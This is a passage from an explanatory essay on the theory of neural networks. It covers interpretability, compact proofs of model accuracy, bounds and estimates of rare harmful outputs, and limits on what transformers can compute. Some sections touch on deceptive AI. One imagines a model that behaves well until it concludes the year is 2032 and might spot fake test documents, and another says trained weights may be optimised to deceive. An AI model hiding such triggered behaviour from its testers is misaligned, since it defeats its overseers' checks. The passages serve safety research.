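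Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that real understanding of a mechanism is more likely to hold up in new situations than a method that happens to work on today's problems. This matters most for behaviour that nobody has thought to test. A detector that recognises known kinds of deception may miss a new kind, while someone who understood the whole computation could in principle notice it.

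Gao also thinks progress is still possible if researchers change the models as well as the methods. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), he and his colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Some were small enough to understand completely. Researchers have also used similarly simple circuits to prove statements about a model's accuracy. But sparse models need far more computation to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so for now they are used for research and don't replace commercial models.

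## Proofs and estimates covering many inputs

Once researchers know which algorithm a network carries out, they can try to prove something about its behaviour on all inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers trained only to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, each with one single-head attention layer and no feed-forward layer. The task suits a proof because the right answer is always clear and the input distribution is known exactly, with all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists equally likely.

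### Proving how accurate a model is

The most obvious proof is to run the model on every list. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. Each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64, and Gross and colleagues could manage lists of at most four numbers.

The shorter proofs use what was found in the weights. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, wherever the two appear in the list, and then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 21 and 20, 21 gets about 77 per cent of the attention.

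Attention is a weighted average, so in these models a mixture of smaller numbers can't produce a wrong answer unless one of them could do so alone. A proof that a model is right about the list 21, 5, 20, 3 therefore only has to check lists made up of 21, a final 3 and at most one of the other two numbers. Across all lists, that leaves roughly 64³ cases. The proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.3 per cent accuracy. The models also get another 4.6 per cent of lists right, but this argument doesn't cover them.

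To shorten the proof further, the researchers had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They treated the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of the number attended to, and assumed the worst case for whatever this approximation left out.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
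| Consider two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The refinement avoids a common way of losing accuracy. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts, y and 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The lead is always 10. But adding the worst case of each part gives 0, because the first part is smallest when y is 0 and the second when y is 10. Moving everything that depends on y into one part before taking the worst case gives the correct value of 10.

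Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for models that more closely matched their simplified account of attention. This may offer a way to choose between rival explanations of one network, since a more faithful explanation should give a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length.

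### Errors that add up

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Simplifying the finished table causes only a small error, but multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried simplifying each matrix separately. The individual errors were also small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless.

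A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a bound based only on their sizes must allow for 100. In a network with many layers, this allowance can grow with each layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

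### Bounds on the answers to one prompt

Another way to avoid these errors is to use only the probabilities the network returns, without analysing its internals. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with up to 70 billion weights. For a single prompt, it puts bounds on the total probability of all undesirable answers, which is the sum Dullien wanted.

At the start, the probability of an acceptable answer could be anything from 0 to 1. At each step, the program takes the most probable unfinished answer and runs the model once to get the probability of each continuation. A fixed rule classifies each finished answer the program reaches as acceptable or not.

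Suppose the first pass gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.2. Two more passes give a probability of 0.9 that the answer ends after "No" and 0.5 that it ends after "Yes". If "No" is acceptable and "Yes" is not, the probability of an acceptable answer is at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and at most 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Further passes can only narrow this range.

This is feasible because probabilities add up to 1. There may be 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, but fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001. The program examines those, and the total probability of the rest makes up the gap between the bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one unfinished answer per pass can do this in fewer passes.

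When answers are long, the gap can be almost as large as possible. If the most probable next token always had a probability of 0.9, even the most probable text would have a probability below 0.001 after 66 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to 16 tokens in a test for leaked email addresses, and to 32 in tests for insecure code and toxic language.

They gave five open models 300 prompts for each test, adding instructions designed to provoke bad answers. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, they proved that 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts had more than a 10 per cent chance of producing a toxic answer. A program that derived equally certain bounds from randomly drawn answers proved this for only 52 prompts and used 3.6 times as many forward passes.

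The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary sampling, which doesn't aim for certainty. According to the bounds, at least 68 per cent of Gemma's answers were toxic on average. Twenty random answers of 32 tokens would normally be enough to show that such a prompt was risky, and they take about 640 forward passes, roughly what *BEAVER* used. Unlike a sampled estimate, the bounds can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

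These sums necessarily depend on the rule for which texts count. In the toxicity test, another neural network scores each text, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic, so the proof is about that network's classifications. For questions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues go back to random sampling. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their email test are risky for each of the five models.

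### Estimates deduced from the weights

A method that worked from a model's weights could cover prompts that nobody has tried. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan to do this without the certainty of proofs, using mechanistic estimates, which are estimates of average behaviour deduced from the weights. The Center, a research organisation, wants to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it would happen too rarely to show up in tests.

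Its example is a detector that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose that each holds for one input in a million and that, from the structure of the model, we know they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

If an event requires three conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and they are independent, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. The estimate depends on that independence, however. If the same rare circumstance caused all three conditions, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

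The Center wants an explanation of a large model's structure in some formal language, which an algorithm would use to make estimates. The explanation might be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable, and the Center does not expect people to understand the structure. In most of mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, researchers want to understand at least part of the network themselves.

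Sampling is the baseline for such an algorithm. Let M(x) be the quantity of interest, such as 1 if the output on input x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Averaging M(x) over N random inputs estimates its mean with an expected squared error of Var(M)/N. If 1 per cent of inputs lead to harmful outputs, the variance is about 0.0099, so 10,000 runs typically estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

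The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well. For every architecture there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that G with the help of π is as accurate as sampling in about the same time. One difficulty is that π could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the Center splits the input into two parts, c and x, and asks for the average over x when c is random. Nobody can write the answers for all possible c into a short explanation. With ε² for 1/N, the condition is

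E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

where E_c and E_x are averages over c and x. G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model.

G must also be mechanistic, though the Alignment Research Center says it has no formal definition of this word. Roughly, the estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a model takes 20 bits as input, a rough argument from its structure gives an average output of 0, and 100 random inputs all produce an output of 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would add up the 100 known cases and keep the estimate of 0 for the other 1,048,476, which gives an average of about 0.0001. Even if the output is always 1, the estimator can give that answer only with an explanation of why.

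This seems perverse, since the sampler is obviously right here. The Center replies that such a regularity can't be an accident, so an explanation must exist. In its small example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are random bits, each 1 half the time, and the task is to estimate how often (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) is true. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, and the explanation is that x₂ appears in both brackets. When there is nothing to explain, the estimator can use its time to check cases one by one. Without a definition of "mechanistic", nobody can strictly prove or refute the general conjecture, but researchers can compare a particular method with sampling on a particular problem.

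### From one neuron to a whole network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have only feed-forward layers, with no attention and no tokens. The task is to estimate the average output for one given set of weights when the inputs are random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

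Consider a single ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, z). If z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output is

∫₀^∞ z exp(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

and the variance of the output is σ²/2 − σ²/2π ≈ 0.34σ². With σ = 1, a sample of 10,000 inputs would typically give the average to within 0.006, while the formula gives it exactly and needs no inputs at all. If z has mean μ instead of 0, the average output is

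μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t.

For a whole network, the simplest version of the method tracks the mean of every neuron and one variance per layer:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply by the weights. If the neurons of the previous layer have means μⱼ and average variance s², a neuron with weights wⱼ receives an input with mean Σⱼ wⱼμⱼ and, assuming independence, variance s² Σⱼ wⱼ².
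3. Treat this input as Gaussian and use the formulas for a single neuron to get the mean and variance of the output.
4. Average the variances across the layer and go on to the next one.

Suppose the first layer has two neurons whose inputs have σ = 1. Each neuron's output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A neuron in the next layer with weights 1 and −0.5 receives an input with mean 0.20 and variance 0.34 × 1.25 = 0.43, so the formula gives an average output of 0.37.

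That can be badly wrong if the first two neurons are related. If they have identical weights, their outputs are always equal and the next neuron receives half of one output. This input is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the true average is 0.20. Using the covariance of the two neurons, which measures how far they vary together, lowers the estimate to 0.24. That is still too high because the input to the second layer isn't Gaussian.

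Cumulants of third and higher order measure such departures, for example lopsidedness, because they are zero for a Gaussian distribution. The first-order cumulants of a set of variables are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulant propagation passes cumulants up to a chosen order K through the network, layer by layer. It has to approximate the effect of the ReLU on them, using a series of polynomials. The amount of computation grows quickly with K, because a layer of 256 neurons has 256² = 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones.

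Random weights help because each neuron in a wide network adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, which makes its input almost Gaussian. Wu and colleagues prove that, for n neurons per layer, their best method reaches an average squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor of n. The theorem averages over random weights and assumes a fixed number of layers, a sufficiently small ε and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. It also ignores constant factors, so by itself it doesn't guarantee a speedup for a network of any particular size.

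For that reason the researchers also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using 17 billion samples per network as the reference. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the method became worse than sampling at K = 4. Its error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling, and it does poorly on narrow networks. It also often takes longer to run, because the researchers have not optimised the code.

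The most relevant results for safety concern rare events. The researchers changed the last step to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the method about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples require. With that much arithmetic, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, but the method's typical error was still under 30 per cent for probabilities around 1 in 570,000.

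These results apply to untrained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the method leaves out everything above order K. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after every training step by identifying which neglected terms have become important. In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates instead of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse once the weights are no longer random.

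### Rare outputs of language models

The evidence from language models is less favourable to estimates based on a model's internals. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments by Hilton and Gabriel Wu on transformers with one, two or four layers. They drew each input token independently, so the inputs weren't real sentences. The methods had to estimate how often a particular token, such as "tree", received the highest score. Hilton and Wu chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running the models a billion times. Each method could use only as much computation as about 100,000 forward passes.

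Their best method based on the model's internal states splits the vector in the last layer into two parts, A and B. Each run gives one A and one B, and the method combines every A with every B as if the two were independent. A thousand runs yield a million combinations, and a sorting trick makes it unnecessary to check each one. The combinations may include an event that never occurred in the actual runs.

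Hilton and Wu tried two versions of importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to produce the output in question and gives each one less weight to compensate. If "forest" in the input often leads to "tree", one can use "forest" a hundred times as often and count each such input as a hundredth of a case. Both versions did better than the method of recombining parts, which did better than plain sampling and a simple Gaussian approximation.

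Importance sampling also uses gradients, which depend on the weights, and Hilton concedes that the distinction between methods that look inside the model and those that don't is somewhat arbitrary. He still expects importance sampling to fail in the cases he worries about most. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Finding the bad behaviour by searching through inputs requires documents that convince the model of the date, and a capable model might detect that they are fake. Someone who could read the mechanism might find the branch that depends on the date without triggering it. But Hilton's own method used only the last layer, so it could not have found such a branch.

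Another option is to extrapolate from the extremes in a sample, as hydrologists do when they estimate a once-in-a-century flood from thirty years of records. For a language model, one could calculate the probability of a harmful answer for each of 1,000 prompts, see how quickly values become rarer as they get higher, and extend the curve to a million prompts. This requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but it assumes that the unseen extremes continue the pattern of the observed ones. The Center does not allow its estimators to make this assumption, which would fail for a model that starts giving harmful answers only in 2032.

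### Can anyone find the explanations?

Even if every regularity has an explanation, it may be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be no better than running the network on sample inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts this argument for finished networks. It proposes watching the training instead and recording each piece of structure as it appears. The Center hopes that producing an explanation this way would take about as long as the training itself, which would roughly double the cost of a model.

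This also partly answers the proofs that analysing networks is intractable in the worst case, since those proofs apply to someone who is given a finished network without its history. But nobody has shown that the history is enough. The same account calls many of the Center's ideas about structure "half-baked" and says that the Center's researchers do not fully understand any non-trivial example.

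The theorem about MLPs assumes Gaussian inputs, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot, and nobody can deduce from the model's weights how many of them want help with homework. The Alignment Research Center proposes measuring the inputs and using deduction only for the model. In the simplest case, one assumes that the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean, estimates the mean from a sample, and then deduces the model's average output. This can be more accurate than averaging the model's outputs on the same sample. The proposal treats inputs and weights differently because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to deceive them, while nothing has optimised the inputs in that way.

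It is unclear whether this division works for language. An explanation can take as given that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that is a fact about the data. But an explanation that also took as given that the model tells the truth would assume what people want to check. The Center proposes to accept only simple facts about the data and to deduce everything that the model computes from them. Its researchers have done little concrete work on this so far, because they want to explain networks in fully specified settings first.

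In the second half of 2026, the Center's executive director thought it very likely that explanations of this kind exist, but saw a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gave the Center about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also thought that if the plan was going to fail, there was a significant chance this would become clear within 6 to 12 months.

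## What the architecture allows a model to compute

A mechanistic estimate applies to one set of weights, so each new model needs its own estimate. A theorem about an architecture holds for every choice of weights, including those of models not yet trained. For example, whatever its weights, a single attention head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

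The expressivity of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute for some choice of weights. Finding weights that compute a function proves that it is in this set, but proving that it isn't requires showing that no weights compute it. Most theorems about expressivity concern whether a single set of weights can work for inputs of every length, because a large enough network can store the answers for short inputs.

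### One changed symbol among many

The standard test case is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The string 1011 has three, so the answer is no. A person can do this for a string of any length by remembering only "even" or "odd" and switching at each 1. The problem also occurs in language. "It is not true that it is not true that it rained" means that it rained, and adding a third "it is not true that" reverses the meaning.

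Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, showed why attention makes parity difficult. Suppose a head gives all n positions equal weight. Its output is an average, so changing one of the values moves it by only 1/n of the change. Training can make the weights unequal, but if every attention score lies between −B and B, no position can get more than

exp(B) / (n exp(−B)) = exp(2B)/n

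With B = 2 this is about 55/n, which is 5.5 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.055 per cent for 100,000. Later layers can magnify the change, but only by a factor that depends on the weights and not on n. Changing any one symbol other than the last therefore moves the final vector by at most C/n for some constant C.

In parity, however, changing one symbol always reverses the answer. On long strings the model must give almost the same probabilities to "even" and "odd", and its loss approaches that of guessing. Its answers could still all be correct, for example if it always gave the right one a probability of 0.5001. Hahn could not exclude this. He points out that a proof that such a transformer can't evaluate logical formulas perfectly would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He did prove a stronger result for "hard" attention, in which a head attends only to the position with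 the highest score. Fixing a small share of the input bits can then make the output independent of nearly all the others, so such a transformer can't compute parity.

### Why training rarely finds parity

Hahn's bound on the effect of one symbol leaves out the rescaling step in real transformers. This step divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so it can turn a tiny difference into a large one. According to Hahn and Rofin's *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), David Chiang and Peter Cholak used it in 2022 to build a transformer that computes parity, but could not get training to produce one. The bound also suggests that transformers should struggle with other tasks that they learn easily, such as reporting the first bit of a long string.

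Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to how training works. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that reverse the answer, averaged over all strings. For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3 because every change reverses the answer, while reporting the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority has 1.5, because no single change reverses the answer for 000 or 111, and two do for each of the other six strings. For n bits, parity's average sensitivity is n, while majority's grows only like √n.

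They prove that if sensitivity grows in proportion to n, then on long enough inputs even a tiny random change to the weights is expected to alter the outputs substantially. Weights that compute parity are therefore surrounded mostly by weights that don't. Gradient descent moves in small steps towards lower loss, so it is unlikely to find such a point. A network that comes very close to one will still fail once the strings are long enough.

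Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Many learned parity at these lengths, but their solutions became more sensitive to changes in the weights as the strings got longer. For majority and the first bit, this sensitivity was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose with length. They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random function of 10 bits. The transformers filled in the rest with a function less sensitive to changes in the input than the true one, so the theory predicts something about the mistakes transformers make when they generalize, as well as which functions they struggle to learn. But it describes only what happens near a solution, not the path that training takes, and it doesn't give a length at which learning should break down.

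### A transformer as a shallow circuit

Another approach compares transformers with circuits in the computer science sense, meaning diagrams of logic gates rather than parts of a trained network. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. One kind of threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k, and another kind outputs 1 if at most k are. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps the circuit takes if all gates work in parallel.

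TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at a constant depth, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. It includes parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. For four bits, one gate tests whether at least two are 1, another tests whether at most two are, and an AND gate combines the results to detect exactly two ones. Other gates detect zero and four ones, and an OR gate outputs 1 in any of these cases. The same construction has depth three for strings of any length.

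Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies in TC⁰, provided its numbers have no more than c log n bits for some constant c. Numbers this short have few possible values. If n is 1,000, two numbers of 10 bits have about a million combinations, which is only n². A circuit of depth three can list all of these and look up the result of any operation on the two numbers. Threshold circuits can also add n such numbers at a fixed depth, as attention requires. Repeating this for each layer gives a total depth of

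3 + (9 + 2a)L

where L is the number of layers and a is the depth of the adding circuit. Neither depends on n.

The assumption about precision is mild. Real models use a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, which is more restrictive than the assumption on very long inputs. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than is practical.

Nobody has proved that the tasks people care about lie outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal list several that transformers could not do perfectly in one pass, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether an arbitrary grammar can generate a given sentence. Their result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Most computer scientists believe that it is. The result also concerns long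 inputs, so a transformer might still solve every case of a practical size.

One suspected exception is the task of working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of rearrangements. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), researchers widely conjecture that this task is outside TC⁰. The four-cup version is inside TC⁰, because rearrangements of four objects have a simpler algebraic structure.

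Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism, which also makes transformers fast to train. Each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper. They suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits.

### What written steps add

The theorem does not cover models that read their own output, as chatbots do when they generate text. A chatbot that writes T tokens before its answer runs T forward passes in sequence, and each can use the results of earlier passes. For the string 1011, it can write "odd, odd, even, odd". Each word depends only on the previous word and one new bit, so no step is very sensitive. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write these steps, its solutions were stable even for strings of about 300 bits. For learning parity, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*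 (2026) derives error bounds that grow exponentially with string length for a single pass, but only linearly with written steps.

Such a sequence of steps is called a chain of thought. How much it adds depends on its length, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows for inputs of length n:

- With about log n steps, a transformer may gain a little power, but still cannot solve systems of linear equations, if the usual conjectures hold.
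- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. This covers the five cups.
- If the number of steps can grow like any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any program, so some questions about its behaviour are undecidable. Few results give a minimum number of steps for a task. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that, with hard attention, parity needs a number of steps proportional to n.

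Given these results, the earlier bounds now limit only what a chatbot can work out without writing. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. It uses the bounds to predict that replacing a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as a row of dots, must reduce the model's accuracy to the ceiling or below, however the model was trained.

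To test this, they used a problem like the one with the cups, restricted to 60 of the 120 arrangements. On long inputs the ceiling is believed to be no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate arrangement solved inputs of every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased this chain, accuracy dropped to that of guessing. Without their chains, open reasoning models given the problem in words also did no better than guessing.

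On the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. The evidence is weaker here because nobody knows how well a model could do on these problems without a chain. A model trained to reason in writing may also do worse without its chain than one trained to answer at once. The drop therefore shows that these models use what they write, but not that the problems require it.

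### Forecasting failure on longer inputs

Membership in TC⁰ is a poor guide to what a transformer will learn, as parity shows. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, tried to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. They use C-RASP, a small programming language that can count the positions at which something holds, add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". A program to check whether brackets match could be:

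opens(i) = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i
bad(i) = closes(i) > opens(i)
accept if there are no bad positions and opens = closes at the end

For "())(" the totals are equal, but position 3 is bad because two brackets have closed and only one has opened. An extended version of the language can also refer to nearby positions and to regular patterns such as every second position.

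Some simple problems have no C-RASP program. Parity is one, because a program can compare counts but has no general way to tell whether a count is odd. Copying an arbitrary string is another, because halfway through a text the program can use only a fixed number of counts from the distant first half. Each count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 20 counts carry about 200 bits, while an arbitrary string of 1,000 zeros and ones contains 1,000 bits. The gap grows as the string gets longer.

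Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised form of training succeeds on every problem that has a C-RASP program. It selects a transformer that is right on all inputs up to length n/2 and has almost the lowest possible score on a measure of complexity. Only finitely many algorithms score low enough to be selected, and once n is large enough, every wrong one fails on some training input. The selected transformer is then right on all inputs up to length n. Ordinary training uses only a sample of inputs and does not use this measure, so experiments are needed to test whether the prediction holds for it.

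The researchers trained transformers on 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The training inputs had lengths up to 50, and the test inputs had lengths from 101 to 150. The researchers found a C-RASP program for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other 4. The transformers succeeded on the longer strings for the 13 languages and failed for the other 4. As predicted, they could also copy longer strings when no symbol occurred twice, a case C-RASP can handle, but had difficulty when symbols repeated. All these problems are in TC⁰, so the circuit bound could not have predicted these differences.

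Not all of these were strictly forecasts. Other researchers had already reported several of the results, and Huang and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at accuracy on lengths up to 100. But whether a program exists is a mathematical fact, so nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

Later work has tested the idea further. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 if the language had a C-RASP program, and consistently got worse if it didn't. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies the test to checking plans. For example, whether a door is open after "open, close, wait, wait" depends on the last action that changed it. This is equivalent to the flip-flop problem, which has no C-RASP program, so the paper predicts that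 transformers will fail on long plans of this type. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a variant, C\*-RASP, whose guarantees also cover tasks with a growing vocabulary.

The theory does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework known, but reports a proof that no algorithm can compute this length for every program. For example, a C-RASP program can decide parity for strings with at most 1,000 ones, by comparing the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on. The theorem therefore guarantees that training on this task will succeed once the inputs are long enough, but they may need to be longer than any that anyone will ever use.

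### What deployed models do

Parity shows how far apart representing, learning and using an algorithm can be. A transformer can represent it in one pass, but training seldom finds a solution that lasts on long strings. With written steps, training finds one easily. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights, trained to reason in writing, scored 98.3 per cent on a parity task. One question in the paper asks whether 71270777577717 contains an even number of sevens. (It has nine.)

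The limits that the early theorems place on parity and repeated negation therefore do not apply to chatbots that write before they answer. A model with access to a shell can also count ones with a line of code, though it may still have to copy the string into the program correctly, and there is no C-RASP program for copying.

Hahn's proof that transformers can't match brackets of several types also has limited relevance to human language, because it concerns unlimited nesting and people rarely nest clauses very deeply. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proved that self-attention can handle brackets nested to any fixed depth.

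The prediction that long inputs cause problems has held up better. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how variables change in a computer program, and tests models on up to 64,000 changes. The table gives the theoretical results for one pass, assuming an idealised form of attention in which precision has to grow.

| Kind of change | Example | Can one pass track it at every length? |
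|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | Yes, with fixed precision |
| Set again | x = 4, later x = 2 | Yes, if precision grows with log n |
| Update from its own value | x = x + 5, wrapping round like a clock | Yes, if precision grows with log n |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | No, if the usual conjecture holds |

Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, their accuracy fell sharply with length, to near zero on the hardest problems. These results match the theory's order of difficulty but not all of its predictions. For flip-flop, which belongs to the second kind, C-RASP predicts that transformers trained on short cases will fail on long ones. The commercial models still did well on this kind, perhaps because they wrote out steps or had much more varied training, while open models clearly got worse.

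Writing out steps does not always help as much as the theorems allow. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that letting models reason in writing substantially improved their accuracy at counting in long texts. But in *SokoBench* (2026), which tests planning on box-pushing puzzles, reasoning models failed completely once the corridors were long enough. The paper attributes this mainly to miscounting, and also reports that models repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens. Keeping a running count in writing is well within what a transformer can express, so no theorem about the architecture predicts this failure.

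## What the training objective and the text imply

Language models make many mistakes that their architecture would let them avoid. Some of these mistakes can be predicted from the training objective and the training text. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, so biologists would expect them to have good spatial memories. In tests they do better than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to models trained mainly to predict the next word of Internet text.

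### Likely answers and familiar tasks

Suppose a model has to turn an input into an output, for example a coded message into plain English. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second how likely the output is as a piece of text. With a simple cipher only one output fits, so the second factor should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some wrong outputs a little credit, and among those the likelier texts have an advantage.

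One of the tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "Annathon" into "Naanguba". Suppose a model gives the correct decoding a fit of 0.9 and "Annabeth" a fit of only 0.02, but "Annabeth" is 100 times more common in text. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 for "Annathon" and 2 for "Annabeth", so "Annabeth" gets a probability of about 0.69. GPT-4 did wrongly answer "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it calculated these two factors, not that models actually do so.

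The test sentences had three levels of probability. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is a likely sentence. Replacing some words with unlikely ones gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the words of such sentences produced the least likely ones. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the least likely ones, although shifting each letter 13 places decodes both. It reversed lists of words with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it was an unlikely one.

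McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 was much better at rot-13 than at rot-2, which moves letters two places. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common on the Internet. GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

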